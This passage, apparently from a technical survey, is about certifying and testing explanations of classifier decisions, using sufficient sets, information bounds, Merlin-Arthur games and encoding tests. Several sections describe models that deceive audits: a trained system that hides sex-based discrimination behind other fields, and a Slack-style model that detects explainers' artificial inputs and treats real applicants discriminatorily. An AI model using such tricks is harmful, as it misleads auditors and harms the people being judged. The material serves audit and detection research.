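The result identifies the fields that largely determine the decisions across the records, but it doesn't explain why the model refused a particular person. The result can also be trivial. If every applicant in the file has a different income, income alone counts as a perfect global set, even if the model never uses it. An auditor can reduce this problem by grouping incomes into bands that each contain many applicants.

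### Why small tables are an exception

None of these hardness results matters much for a form with 14 fields, because a computer can test every possible set. There are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 of them. For each set, the auditor estimates its sufficiency, which is the probability that the decision stays the same, from n random draws. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on the averages of random draws, the chance that one estimate is too high by 0.02 or more is at most exp(−2n × 0.02²). Allowing for all the sets together requires

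16,384 × exp(−0.0008n) ≤ 0.05,

which holds when n is at least 15,875. With about 15,900 draws per set, the auditor can therefore be 95% confident that no estimate is more than 0.02 too high. Any set with an estimate of 0.97 or more is then δ-sufficient for δ = 0.95. The auditor can choose the smallest such set without making new draws, because the guarantee covers every set at once.

The whole calculation takes about 260 million runs of the model for each applicant. At 100,000 runs per second, that is 43 minutes.

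To prove that no smaller set is enough, the auditor must also limit how far an estimate can fall below the true value. Raising the number of draws to about 16,750 per set covers errors in both directions with the same joint confidence. Suppose a set of four fields has an estimate of 0.98, and every set of three or fewer has an estimate below 0.93. The auditor can then report that the smallest set for δ = 0.95 has four fields. If a smaller set had an estimate between 0.93 and 0.97, the auditor would need more draws to determine whether that set is enough.

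Each additional field doubles the number of sets. With 30 fields there are more than a billion, and testing them all would take about ten years at the same speed. But only 31,931 of those sets have four fields or fewer, and an auditor could test all of these in both directions in about an hour and a half.

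## Proving bounds on the number of bits

The size of a sufficient set bounds how many features a decision depends on. To report bits instead, an auditor needs a bound on mutual information that holds with a stated confidence, and its availability depends on whether it is an upper or a lower bound. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) proves that no method can establish a large lower bound from a realistic number of samples without making assumptions about the distribution they come from.

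### Why samples can't certify hundreds of bits

Suppose an auditor has 10,000 different loan applications and a hidden layer's activations for each. The applications may come from an almost endless population, and the layer may carry hundreds of bits about each one. But the applications could also have been picked at random from a list of 10 billion that were themselves drawn from that population. The chance that such a sample contains the same entry twice is only 0.5%, and without a repeat it looks exactly like a sample from the whole population. An application picked from the list has an entropy of at most log₂(10¹⁰) = 33.2 bits, so no layer can carry more than that about it.

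A method that makes no assumptions must give correct bounds in both cases. If its lower bounds are correct 99% of the time, it can report a bound above 33.2 bits at most about 1.5% of the time, however much information the layer carries.

McAllester and Stratos use a similar substitution in their proof. They keep the common values of a variable and replace the rare ones with a limited number of equally likely values, few enough to limit the entropy but too many for repeats to show up in the sample. They conclude that if a method's lower bounds are correct at least 99% of the time for every distribution, then with probability at least 96% its result from N samples is at most

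2 ln N + 5,

for any N of 50 or more. This figure is in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give, and one nat is 1.44 bits. With 10,000 samples the limit is 34 bits.

A related theorem gives a simpler limit, ln N, which is about 13 bits for 10,000 samples. It applies to the Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from q, which includes mutual information as a special case, when the analyst knows p exactly but has only samples from q. The proof replaces q with a mixture that draws from p with probability 1/N and from q otherwise. The divergence of p from this mixture is at most ln N. But there is at least a one in four chance that N draws from the mixture include none from p, in which case they look just like draws from q. A method that is reliable for the mixture therefore can't often report more than ln N for q.

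Some popular estimators run into this problem directly. The Mutual Information Neural Estimator (MINE) trains a network f to maximise

E_p[f] − ln E_q[e^f],

which never exceeds the divergence if both averages are exact. However, a few rare values with an enormous e^f can dominate the second average, and a sample will probably miss them. Allowing for one missed value with probability 1/N brings the estimate down to ln N at most. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the published proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples.

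Under the 2 ln N + 5 limit, certifying 100 bits would take at least 90 trillion samples. If a layer is claimed to carry hundreds of bits about an image, only an upper bound on that number can therefore be certified. The noise bottleneck gives an upper bound that holds on average, but it can be very loose.

For large amounts of information, McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating two entropies by the code lengths of fitted predictors and subtracting one from the other. This estimate did better than existing lower-bound methods in their synthetic tests but, like the code-length saving, it is not a bound.

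Information about a yes/no decision is at most one bit, so the limit isn't a problem here. For the five-feature lending rule, the auditor can fit a predictor to earlier records and keep its probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, so that no decision has a code length above 4.3 bits. If the predictor gives a probability of 0.95 to the actual outcome of each of 10,000 new decisions, the average code length is 0.074 bits. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.058 bits for sampling error, and allowing for uncertainty about the approval rate lowers the entropy estimate for the decision from 0.928 to 0.914 bits. The auditor can then state with 95% confidence that the five features carry at least 0.914 − 0.074 − 0.058 = 0.78 bits about the decision.

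### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

This certificate covers all five features together, but an auditor often needs to certify only that the few features presented as the reason for a decision carry information about it. In a table, the auditor can count how many records with the same values for those features got the same decision. This doesn't work with photographs, because a group of pixels large enough to indicate the class almost never appears exactly in another photograph.

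Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, replace the missing counts with error rates. Their method uses three programs, named after the characters in a type of interactive proof, in which a prover tries to convince a verifier:

- Arthur is the classifier. He sees only a selection, which is a small set of features with their values, and may answer "don't know".
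- Merlin sees the whole input and selects features that lead Arthur to the correct class.
- Morgana also sees the whole input, but selects features that lead Arthur to the wrong class. Arthur doesn't know whether a selection comes from her or from Merlin.

Morgana is necessary because Merlin and Arthur could otherwise develop a private code. For the lender that approves whenever x1 is 1, Merlin could show x4 for every approved applicant and x5 for every refused one. Arthur could then name every decision correctly by looking at which feature he receives, even though neither feature affects the decision. Morgana can break this code by showing x5 for an approved applicant. Once Arthur learns to answer "don't know" to both features, Merlin has to show x1.

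Two error rates describe how well this works. The completeness error, ε_c, is the share of inputs for which Arthur fails to name the correct class from Merlin's selection. The soundness error, ε_s, is the share for which Arthur names the wrong class from Morgana's selection. Each rate is measured separately for the two classes, and the higher value is used. An answer of "don't know" counts as an error only when the selection comes from Merlin.

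### From error rates to bits

The precision of a selection is the probability that another input containing the same selection belongs to the same class. It plays the role of δ in a δ-sufficient set with conditional draws, except that it concerns the true class instead of the model's decision. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that the average precision of Merlin's selections is at least

1 − ε_c − (κ/α)ε_s / [1 − ε_c + (κ/α)ε_s/B],

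where B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. The other two quantities are κ, which describes the data, and α, which compares Morgana's strength with Merlin's.

A second inequality converts precision into bits. On average, learning that an input contains Merlin's selection removes at least

H(class) − H_b(precision)

bits of uncertainty about its class, where H_b(p) is the entropy of a yes/no outcome with probability p. If the formula guarantees a precision of only one half or less, it certifies no information.

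For two equally common classes with ε_c = 0.05 and ε_s = 0.02, the results are:

| κ/α | Average precision at least | Information at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.63 bits |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.45 bits |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.36 bits |
| 11 | 0.76 | 0.21 bits |
| 39 | 0.50 | 0 bits |

Small errors put the bound well below the maximum of one bit. Even if Morgana never succeeded, a completeness error of 5% would reduce the certified information to 0.71 bits.

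An average precision of 0.93 also guarantees little about any one applicant. By Markov's inequality, it implies only that at least 65% of inputs have a selection with a precision of 0.8 or more. If the average precision is 0.84, this lower bound drops to 19%.

### Asymmetric feature correlation

The factor κ, called the asymmetric feature correlation, accounts for data in which Merlin and Arthur can succeed with uninformative selections and Morgana can rarely exploit this. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate this with 14 pictures. The first class has six pictures, each of a different fish, and one picture of six fruits. The second has six pictures of one fruit each and one picture of all six fish.

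Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second. Arthur classifies 12 of the 14 pictures correctly, and Morgana can fool him only on the two crowded ones. But each fish appears once in each class, so a particular fish is equally likely to come from either. The precision is therefore 0.5, which corresponds to 0 bits of information about the class.

Calculating κ here involves only the pictures that contain fish. In the second class, a given fish is in every such picture, while in the first it is in one out of six, so the ratio is 6. In general, κ is the largest value this ratio can take, on average over the inputs involved, for any choice of class and collection of selections.

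Ignoring κ can make the certificate badly wrong. With 100 kinds of fish and fruit instead of six, both error rates drop to 1/101. Setting κ to 1 would certify a precision of 0.98 and 0.86 bits of information, although the true values are still 0.5 and 0. With the correct value, κ = 100, the formula gives a precision of at least 0.49 and certifies zero bits.

Nobody has a practical way to measure κ on complex data. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that it can't exceed the number of different selections that one input offers, but for arbitrary sets of pixels that number grows exponentially with image size. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) argues that exploiting a large κ is computationally hard, because finding the right selections is closely related to finding unusually dense parts of a network of connections. Training is therefore less likely to arrive at such a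 scheme by accident. This is less reassuring if the developer also prepared the data, because planting a pattern can be much easier than finding one.

### The strength of the adversary

A low soundness error means little if Morgana is poor at finding selections that fool Arthur. The relative success rate, α, corrects for this. It compares how often Morgana fools Arthur on inputs of the wrong class that contain a selection Merlin has used successfully with how often Merlin convinces him in the right class. If Morgana succeeds a quarter as often as Merlin, α is 0.25, which has the same effect on the certificate as multiplying κ by 4.

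Morgana only has to find the selections that Merlin uses, not every possible weakness, but even this can be much harder for her than for Merlin. In one constructed example, every image in the first class has a few non-zero pixels whose values add up to a fixed total, and Merlin shows exactly those pixels. An image in the second class contains the same pixels among many others. To fool Arthur, Morgana has to find the pixels that add up to the total, which is an NP-hard problem. Merlin and Arthur could therefore classify every image correctly using selections that carry no information about the class.

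Wäldchen and colleagues expect α to be reasonably large on real data if Morgana's algorithm is at least as powerful as Merlin's. In an audit, the developer supplies Merlin and the auditor supplies Morgana, so a developer with far more computing power could make a weak explanation look sound.

### Where both assumptions can be proved

For small tables, an auditor can replace both assumptions with proven values. Suppose a form has 11 fields and Merlin may show only one. Merlin then has 11 possible selections for each input, so κ is at most 11. Morgana can try all 11, which makes α at least 1. With the error rates in the table above, the auditor can certify at least 0.21 bits without knowing anything else about the data.

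The cap rises quickly with the size of the selection. Two fields out of 11 give 55 possible pairs, and at a soundness error of 0.02 the formula certifies nothing. If Morgana succeeds in only one case in a thousand, the formula certifies a precision of about 0.90 and 0.51 bits. Exhaustive search remains feasible well beyond 55 combinations, since there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven fields out of 14.

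An exhaustive Morgana also allows a theorem that doesn't involve κ. If Arthur fails on a share ε of all inputs, with either Merlin's or Morgana's selection, then Merlin's selections completely determine the class on the remaining inputs. In the picture example, the remaining inputs are the 12 pictures with a single fish or fruit. The result is exact, but reporting it without describing the excluded inputs would be misleading, because the two excluded pictures are the reason a fish is uninformative.

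The error rates themselves come from a test sample, so they need a margin too. For N test inputs in each class, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

√(ln(4/η) / 2N)

with confidence 1 − η. At 95% confidence and 5,000 inputs per class, that is 0.021, more than the entire soundness error in the worked example. An exact binomial calculation is much tighter for rare events. If Morgana fools Arthur in none of the 5,000 cases, it limits the soundness error to about 0.001 at the same joint confidence. Neither margin covers a change in the population, such as a different mix of applicants next year.

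### Tests on digits

Wäldchen and colleagues tested the precision bound on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9. These images are simple enough that several can share the same few pixel values, so the researchers could estimate the actual precision by counting. For example, 13 images shared the pixel values Merlin selected from one 4, and all of them were 4s.

The calculated bound, which assumes that κ and α are of order 1, was always below the measured precision. This is consistent with the assumption but doesn't confirm it, because κ could be larger when the bound is loose. The bound was close to the measured precision for large selections and far below it for very small ones.

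One cause was that Arthur tended to give up on one of the classes when he saw few pixels. The lending rule shows how this weakens the guarantee. If Merlin may show two features, he can prove every refusal with one zero from each condition. He can also prove the eight approvals in which x1 and x2 are both 1, but not the other three, which depend on x3, x4 and x5. The completeness error in the worse class is therefore 3/11, and the theorem guarantees a precision of only 0.73. The actual average is 0.96, because the successful selections are perfect and the unsuccessful ones still carry some information.

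The bound also depended on the algorithms used for Merlin and Morgana. It was tightest when both were optimisers or both were neural networks. It was pessimistic when Merlin was a network trained in advance and Morgana was an optimiser that could tailor its selection to each test image.

In another test, with five digits, the researchers removed Morgana. Arthur's error rate stayed low even when the selected pixels carried little information about the digit, so Arthur was evidently inferring the digit from which pixels Merlin chose instead of from their content. With Morgana present, this signalling disappeared, and Arthur made more errors when shown few pixels.

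### Hiding a protected attribute

The second experiment used census records and a deliberately discriminatory task, which was to accept men and reject women. Merlin could show Arthur one field. Wäldchen and colleagues then penalised Merlin for showing "sex", to test whether the system could discriminate while concealing that it did.

| Soundness required | Penalty for showing "sex" | Result |
|---|---|---|
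| No | None | Merlin shows "sex", and Arthur discriminates successfully |
| No | 3.5 | Merlin shows "education" for men and "hours per week" for women, and Arthur still discriminates |
| Yes | 3.5 | Merlin shows "sex" despite the penalty |
| Yes | 10 | Merlin hides "sex", and Arthur's accuracy falls to 45% |

The second row shows a trained system using the private code from the lending example. Someone who read only the explanations would conclude that the program considered education and working hours. When soundness was required, the program had to either reveal the discrimination or stop discriminating.

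For comparison, the researchers trained six ordinary networks on the same task, penalising each one whenever a different standard explanation method highlighted "sex". Every network was more than 98% accurate, and none of the explanations gave "sex" much weight.

The researchers obtained these results after removing the fields "relationship" and "marital status", which correlate strongly with sex. When those fields were included, Merlin hid "sex" under the heavy penalty, but Arthur still discriminated with 71% accuracy, mostly by using "relationship". The theory permits this because "relationship" carries information about sex. A certificate can show that a field is informative, but the auditor still has to decide whether the field is a proxy for something the lender may not use.

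The experiment shows how the adversary changes behaviour, but it doesn't certify a number of bits. It required a soundness of at least 90%, which allows a soundness error of 0.1. With that error, and with κ proven only to be at most 11, the theorem would certify nothing, even if Arthur made no mistakes with Merlin's selections.

### Applying the method to an audit

The classifier has to be built for this purpose. An ordinary credit model reads the whole application, so it would have to be retrained on small selections to serve as Arthur. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that regulators could require high completeness and soundness for commercial systems such as hiring software. Under their proposal, the system's past decisions would be used as the correct answers, and auditors would run their own Morgana.

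An auditor could also train a Merlin and an Arthur on the recorded decisions of an existing model. The certificate would then describe how the selected features relate to those decisions in the population, as conditional draws do. It would not show which features the original model uses.

Another practical problem is that Merlin receives the correct class along with the input in these experiments. A lender deciding on a new application doesn't know the correct class. Some other program would have to propose a decision first, and Merlin would then select evidence for it. Arthur's answer would still depend on the selected evidence, but the proposal could depend on anything in the application.

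### More classes and larger images

The original theory covers two classes. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) extends it to more by treating each class as a separate yes/no question about whether the image belongs to it. The paper also runs the game on concepts instead of pixels. For photographs, CLIP scores how well each image matches each word in a fixed vocabulary, and Merlin shows Arthur 32 of those scores.

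This made a large difference to completeness, which here is simply Arthur's accuracy with Merlin's selections:

| Images | Ordinary network (ResNet-50) | Merlin-Arthur on pixels | Merlin-Arthur on concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 81% | 15% | 83% |
| ImageNet | 76% | 35% | 67% |
| COCOLogic | 66% | 43% | 75% |

Soundness was above 96% for both Merlin-Arthur versions on all three collections. An Arthur who always answered "don't know" would score 100%, so soundness means little by itself, as the pixel version's results show.

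This method is more accurate but less useful for measuring dependence on the input, because each concept score is calculated from the whole image. Selecting 32 concepts therefore doesn't limit which pixels the decision depends on. The guarantee covers the concepts but not the program that extracts them.

The extension to many classes also leaves very little information to certify. With 100 equally common classes, the answer to "is it this class?" has an entropy of 0.08 bits, because it is nearly always no. The inequality gives a positive number of bits only if the average precision exceeds 99%. Turan and colleagues acknowledge that κ and α can't in general be estimated from data, and that precision is hard to measure when concept scores are continuous and selections don't recur. They use the theory to motivate their method, and report completeness and soundness rather than certified bits.

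### Answers based on documents

*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) adapts the game to language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Parcalabescu explains the method in an Aleph Alpha article of the same name. A program gives each sentence of the document a leave-one-out score. Merlin then hides the sentences that matter least, and Morgana hides those that matter most. Arthur, the language model, should answer from Merlin's version and abstain on Morgana's.

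Text has no fixed list of classes, so the researchers score each answer as correct or incorrect, a yes/no outcome that carries at most one bit. They combine Arthur's two kinds of failure into a single error rate e and certify 1 − H_b(e) bits. An error rate of 5% gives 0.71 bits, 10% gives 0.53 and 25% gives 0.19. To keep the maximum at one bit, they include only questions that the model answers correctly with the original documents.

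In the developers' own tests, training with Merlin and Morgana raised this score by up to 0.38 across five sets of questions. It also reduced wrong answers by 18 to 20 percentage points, compared with standard training, when the document didn't contain enough information.

Parcalabescu claims that choosing the sentences approximately can only make the bound more conservative, but this holds only for some errors. It holds for a weak Merlin, who lowers completeness, and for a Morgana who leaves the decisive sentence in place, because Arthur then answers when he should have abstained. Morgana's error is likely when a document repeats a fact, because leave-one-out scores tend to miss such facts. But if Morgana removes the evidence and overlooks remaining text that would have misled Arthur, the score is too high. The α in the original theorem corrects for this error. The researchers report that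 their choices agreed closely with an exhaustive search, which reduces the concern for the documents they checked.

A perfect score of one bit would show that Arthur answers correctly when the evidence is there and abstains when it isn't. The score would be the same whether the evidence was one clause or ten pages, so it would not measure how much of a document the answer used.

### Proofs and explanations measured in bits

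Two related lines of research measure explanations of a model's behaviour, and their figures are easy to confuse with input dependence. Gross, Agrawal, Chan and colleagues wrote compact proofs that a small transformer reaches at least a certain accuracy. Checking every input gives the tightest bound but the longest proof, while proofs that use an understanding of the network's structure are shorter and give looser bounds. Surprise accounting scores an explanation by adding the bits needed to state it to the bits of surprise that remain, much like a two-part code. For example, suppose a logic circuit with eight yes/no inputs outputs "true" in all 256 cases. With no explanation, the surprise is 256 bits, one for each case. Pointing out that the last gate is an OR, which gives "true" three times out of four on random inputs, reduces the total to about 107 bits. A full explanation, that one half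 of the circuit is the negation of the other, takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise. Yet the circuit's output doesn't depend on its input at all, so the mutual information is 0 bits and the smallest sufficient set is empty.

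## Testing whether an explanation misleads

Most explanations an auditor receives come without a certificate. Their features may look plausible and still mislead in several ways, each of which needs its own test. The choice of features may reveal the decision even though their values have nothing to do with it. The developer may have picked the most convenient of several valid reasons. The explanation may also depend on how the model reacts to artificial inputs, and someone may even have built the model to behave well on those inputs.

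### When the choice of features reveals the decision

Ordinary explainers can also produce a private code like the one Merlin and Arthur can develop. Suppose a lender approves half of all applicants, and its explainer shows the postcode for every approval and the age for every refusal. The choice of field then carries one bit about the decision, even if neither postcode nor age is related to approval.

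An image mask can encode the label in its choice of pixels. There are about 2²⁶⁴ ways to choose 50 pixels out of 784, so the choice can carry up to 264 bits, while naming one of ten digits takes only 3.3. Even a single pixel's position can carry up to 9.6 bits. These are upper limits, and a mask that keeps the same pixels in every image carries no bits.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that training can produce such a code unintentionally. They studied methods that train two networks together. A selector sees the whole input and picks some features, and a predictor sees only those features and predicts the class. They proved that the best solution selects at most one feature per input if the input determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and each selected feature adds to a penalty. The selector classifies the input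 itself and tells the predictor the class through which feature it selects.

To detect this, they introduced EVAL-X, which trains a separate evaluator on randomly chosen features. Each feature has an even chance of being kept, whatever the input, so the evaluator can't learn a code from the choice. It then tries to name the class from the features that the explainer selected. On handwritten digits, a network that saw every pixel was 97.8% accurate, and the explainers compared as follows:

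| Explainer | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel per image) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The paper's own method, REAL-X, also trains its predictor on random selections. On chest X-rays, where half the patients had an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Two radiologists ranked the four explainers on 50 X-rays, giving REAL-X an average rank of 1.08 and L2X an average of 3.57.

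The exact EVAL-X figures are somewhat uncertain because the evaluator is trained on images that keep each of 784 pixels with probability one half. These images nearly always keep between 350 and 434 pixels, so the evaluator gets almost no training on single pixels. This may explain some of L2X's fall. But nobody can identify 96% of digits from the brightness of one pixel, so the conclusion still holds. On data with only 11 features, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible subsets and found that EVAL-X gave slightly lower scores than these models but a similar ranking.

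### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) define this failure precisely in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. An explanation encodes if, among inputs that share the values it shows, the label still depends on whether the explainer selected those features. The postcode example meets this definition because, among applicants from the same postcode, the lender approved everyone whose explanation shows the postcode and refused everyone else.

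The definition also covers a less obvious case, in which one feature determines which other feature matters. Suppose a lender looks at salary for employees and at profit for the self-employed. Employment status, salary and profit are each a fair coin toss, and the decision matches the relevant figure 90% of the time. An explainer that shows only the relevant figure hides the role of employment status. Someone who knows that an applicant has a high salary, but not whether the lender used it, should expect approval with probability 0.7. Learning that the explainer showed the salary raises this to 0.9, because it shows salary only for employees.

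EVAL-X can fail to detect this. Its score is a code length with the sign reversed, so shorter codes rank higher. The explanation above takes 0.64 bits per decision, so it ranks above always showing employment status, which is uninformative but doesn't encode and takes 1 bit. Showing employment status together with the relevant figure also doesn't encode, and it takes only 0.47 bits. Puli and colleagues prove that the best possible EVAL-X score always belongs to an explanation that doesn't encode. But when a limit on the number of features makes that score unattainable, an explanation that encodes can score higher than one that doesn't.

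Their remedy, STRIPE-X, adds a penalty for the information that the selection carries about the label once the values are known:

I(selected; label | values shown).

For the explanation that hides employment status, this is 0.147 bits. Multiplying it by 20 raises the total from 0.64 to 3.57 bits. The total for an honest explanation never exceeds the entropy of the label, which is 1 bit here, so a higher total indicates encoding if the estimates are accurate.

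The paper tests these scores on images divided into four patches, two showing a colour and two showing a cat or a dog. The colour determines which animal patch gives the image its label. The table also includes ROAR, a removal test that hides the selected features and retrains the classifier on the rest. All entries are in bits per label, converted from the paper's natural logarithms.

| Explanation | Bits per label after removal and retraining (ROAR, higher is better) | Bits per label from the values shown (EVAL-X, lower is better) | With the penalty (STRIPE-X, lower is better) |
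|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the deciding animal (honest) | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Always the bottom-right animal (honest) | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| A patch whose position signals the label | 0.74 | 1.00 | 8.58 |
| A patch whose content suggests the label | 1.00 | 0.59 | 1.88 |
| The deciding animal without the colour | 1.00 | 0.59 | 1.26 |

ROAR gave two encoding explanations the same score as the best non-encoding one. Only STRIPE-X ranked both non-encoding explanations above all three encoding ones. REAL-X was designed to prevent encoding, but it still encoded when Puli and colleagues restricted it to one patch, showing the deciding animal without the colour for every image.

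Explanations written by a language model can have the same fault. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3 to judge the sentiment of short film reviews and to select all the words it had relied on. Some reviews ended with an instruction to reverse the two adjectives, so the ending determined which adjective described the film. In more than 70% of cases, the model selected the right adjective but left out the ending. The STRIPE-X total was 4.0 bits, above the limit of 1 bit.

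As in a code-length audit, the labels should be the model's own decisions. If a set of features is strictly sufficient, the choice of features can't add information about the decision, because their values already determine it. If the set keeps a yes/no decision the same in 95% of conditional draws, the choice can add at most 0.29 bits. For other explanations, a simple first test is to hide all the values and try to predict the decisions from the names or positions of the selected features. In the census experiment with Merlin and Arthur, this test would have exposed the program that showed "education" for men and "hours per week" for women.

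### When several reasons are valid

An explanation that passes all these tests can still be one of many that do. Applicant B (00000) has six minimal sufficient sets, each of which pairs x1 or x2 with one of x3, x4 and x5. No feature belongs to all six. If the lender preferred not to discuss x5, it could truthfully show any of the four sets that leave x5 out.

The intersection of all the sufficient sets contains the features that no valid explanation can omit. A feature belongs to every sufficient set exactly when changing that feature alone can alter the decision, so the auditor can find the intersection with one check per feature, without listing the sets. For applicant A (11000), changing x1 or x2 alone leads to a refusal, and no other single change does, so the intersection is x1 and x2. For B it is empty, so any single reason the lender shows is replaceable.

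The union of the minimal sets contains every feature that could appear in an explanation with no unnecessary features. The union is again x1 and x2 for A, and all five features for B. A protected attribute in the union deserves attention even if the lender's explanation leaves it out. Finding the union is harder in general, but finding one minimal set that contains the attribute proves that it belongs. The auditor can look for such a set by removing features one at a time, trying to remove the protected attribute last. For B, leaving x5 until last leads to the set x2 and x5. Failing to find a set this way doesn't prove that none exists.

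The union and intersection also leave out how the features combine. A full list of the minimal sets shows this, but it can be very long. If a rule follows the majority of 29 binary features and an applicant has a 1 for all of them, the list contains more than 77 million minimal sets, each with 15 features.

For B, the two contrastive reasons (x1 with x2, and x3 with x4 and x5) give the same information as the six minimal sets in a shorter form, because those sets are all the ways to pick one feature from each reason. B can also see from the two reasons what would have led to an approval, which none of the six sets shows.

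*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* describes a "complete" explanation as one that is sufficient and necessary, with nothing superfluous. If "necessary" means that changing only the listed features can alter the decision, B has five complete explanations, such as x1, x2 and x3. This stricter standard gives the developer fewer explanations to choose from, but still leaves a choice.

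*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) generates a mask before classification, so the classifier sees only the masked image. The masks show what was enough for the prediction, but the paper similarly advises against treating them as a complete account of the decision. It also reports that on some medical images, discarding the large black background was enough to meet the limit on mask size. A mask that discards most of such an image may therefore discard very little of the area showing the patient.

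### Small subsets that make no sense to people

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found that classifiers can be confident about pixels in which people see nothing. They masked pixels one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal reduced the classifier's confidence least. On small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, on average fewer than 5% of the pixels were enough for 99% confidence.

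A ResNet-18 classifier was 95.2% accurate on full images and 94.8% accurate when given only the best 5% of pixels in each. Four people who looked at 100 of these masked images identified 19.2% of them, compared with roughly 94% for people who see the full photographs. On ImageNet, a classifier needed about 9% of an image to reach 90% confidence, and the pixels were often near the border. For example, the pixels for a pizza included the plate and the table, and those for a traffic light were in the sky.

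Carter and colleagues attribute the problem to the model and its training data. They call it overinterpretation: a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image with no meaningful content. To show that the patterns are real, they trained new classifiers on only the 5% subsets. These reached 95.0% accuracy on the corresponding subsets of test images, while classifiers trained on random 5% subsets reached 51.3%.

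This argument is weaker because the new classifiers could have learned the label partly from information encoded in the positions of the kept pixels. The choice of 51 pixels from 1,024 can carry about 288 bits, and it depended on the class the original model had predicted. Training another classifier on the positions alone, with every kept pixel painted the same colour, would help to separate the information in the positions from the information in the colours.

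*Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) attributes the problem to the method instead. For randomly chosen images and labels, a gradient-based search on vision transformers always found a subset of the image's pixels that produced the chosen label with over 90% confidence. The paper compares the search to an adversarial attack, which looks for inputs that make a model fail. If a few pixels from a photo of a dog can produce the label "teapot", finding a few that produce "dog" reveals little about why the model recognised the dog.

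Under strict sufficiency, no set of an input's features can guarantee a decision different from the model's, because the original input is one of the possible completions. But a set can pass the test for a different decision if the test uses a single masking value or allows exceptions. For example, holding applicant A's x3 at 0 makes refusal 75% likely, although the lender approved A.

The two papers are compatible, because a small subset can reveal a weakness in the model without explaining its original decision. As further evidence of a weakness, Carter and colleagues found that misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones, even though the classifiers were less confident about the misclassified images. Randomly dropping a fifth of the pixels in training and testing led to larger subsets. It also raised ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted images from 75.1%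 to 80.4% and lowered its accuracy on normal images by one percentage point.

The subsets are much less convincing as explanations of particular decisions. Subsets found with one ResNet-18 gave 94.8% accuracy on that network but only 25.8% on another trained the same way. For one type of network, the selected pixels clustered along the bottom edge only because of how the search broke ties. An auditor can test an explanation by searching for an equally small subset that supports a different decision. If one is easy to find, the original subset is weak evidence of what the model relied on.

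Carter and colleagues also warn against rejecting an explanation just because it looks like nonsense. If the model relies on meaningless patterns, a faithful explanation has to show them, and a method designed to produce sensible pictures would hide the problem.

### Removing features, with and without retraining

Removal tests, such as the degradation test for heatmaps, delete the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the model's performance falls. Performance may fall partly because inputs with deleted features differ from those the model was trained on.

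The random subsets in Carter and colleagues' experiment show how large this effect can be. When the images kept only a random 5% of their pixels, the original ResNet-18 was right 10% of the time, the same as guessing among ten classes. A network trained on such images was right 51% of the time, so the remaining pixels contained a good deal of information about the class that the original network couldn't use.

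ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, retrains the classifier after each removal so that images with holes are no longer unfamiliar to it. This creates two other problems. The retrained network is a different model, so its accuracy reflects information in the remaining pixels that the audited model may not use. It can also learn from the holes themselves. If an explainer removes a pixel on the left of cat images and on the right of dog images, the new network can identify the animal from the position of the gap.

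Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR can also give a perfect score to an explanation that encodes. In the example with salary and profit, the explainer selects the salary for employees and the profit for the self-employed. Once the selected value is removed, nothing left in the application predicts the decision, so ROAR gives the explanation a perfect score even though it omits employment status.

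Another approach is to fill in the removed pixels so well that retraining is unnecessary. ROAD, which Rong and colleagues proposed in 2022, replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the mask harder to detect. A more capable fill, such as an inpainting network, can put back what the test removed, and *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) gives the example of a dog's snout.

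Tests without retraining are more relevant to an audit of an existing model, provided the auditor tries more than one way of filling in the removed features and compares the result with removing the same number of features at random. Retraining is more useful for checking whether other features contain the same information.

Weight randomisation is a more basic test, which replaces the model's trained weights with random ones. If the explanation hardly changes, it mostly reflects the input. Schulz and colleagues applied this test to their heatmaps. Jethani and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues, which found that some gradient-based methods give acceptable-looking explanations even for models with random weights. A variant of this test retrains the model on shuffled labels.

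Passing this test is only a minimum requirement. The explainer that shows postcodes for approvals and ages for refusals would pass easily, because randomizing the model's weights changes its decisions and therefore the fields the explainer shows.

### Models built to deceive the test

All the tests so far assume that the model treats artificial inputs as it treats real ones. Wäldchen and colleagues cite several demonstrations that a developer can design a network to manipulate its explanations. In the best-known attack, from Slack and colleagues in 2020, the model first checks whether an input looks artificial. It then applies a discriminatory rule to real people and a harmless one to the artificial inputs that explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP generate.

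Suppose every real loan application satisfies ten consistency rules, such as an age that matches the date of birth. A random completion satisfies each rule independently with probability one half, so only one in 1,024 looks real. The program approves an application that looks real only if the applicant belongs to a favoured group, and approves one that doesn't look real only if x3 is 1.

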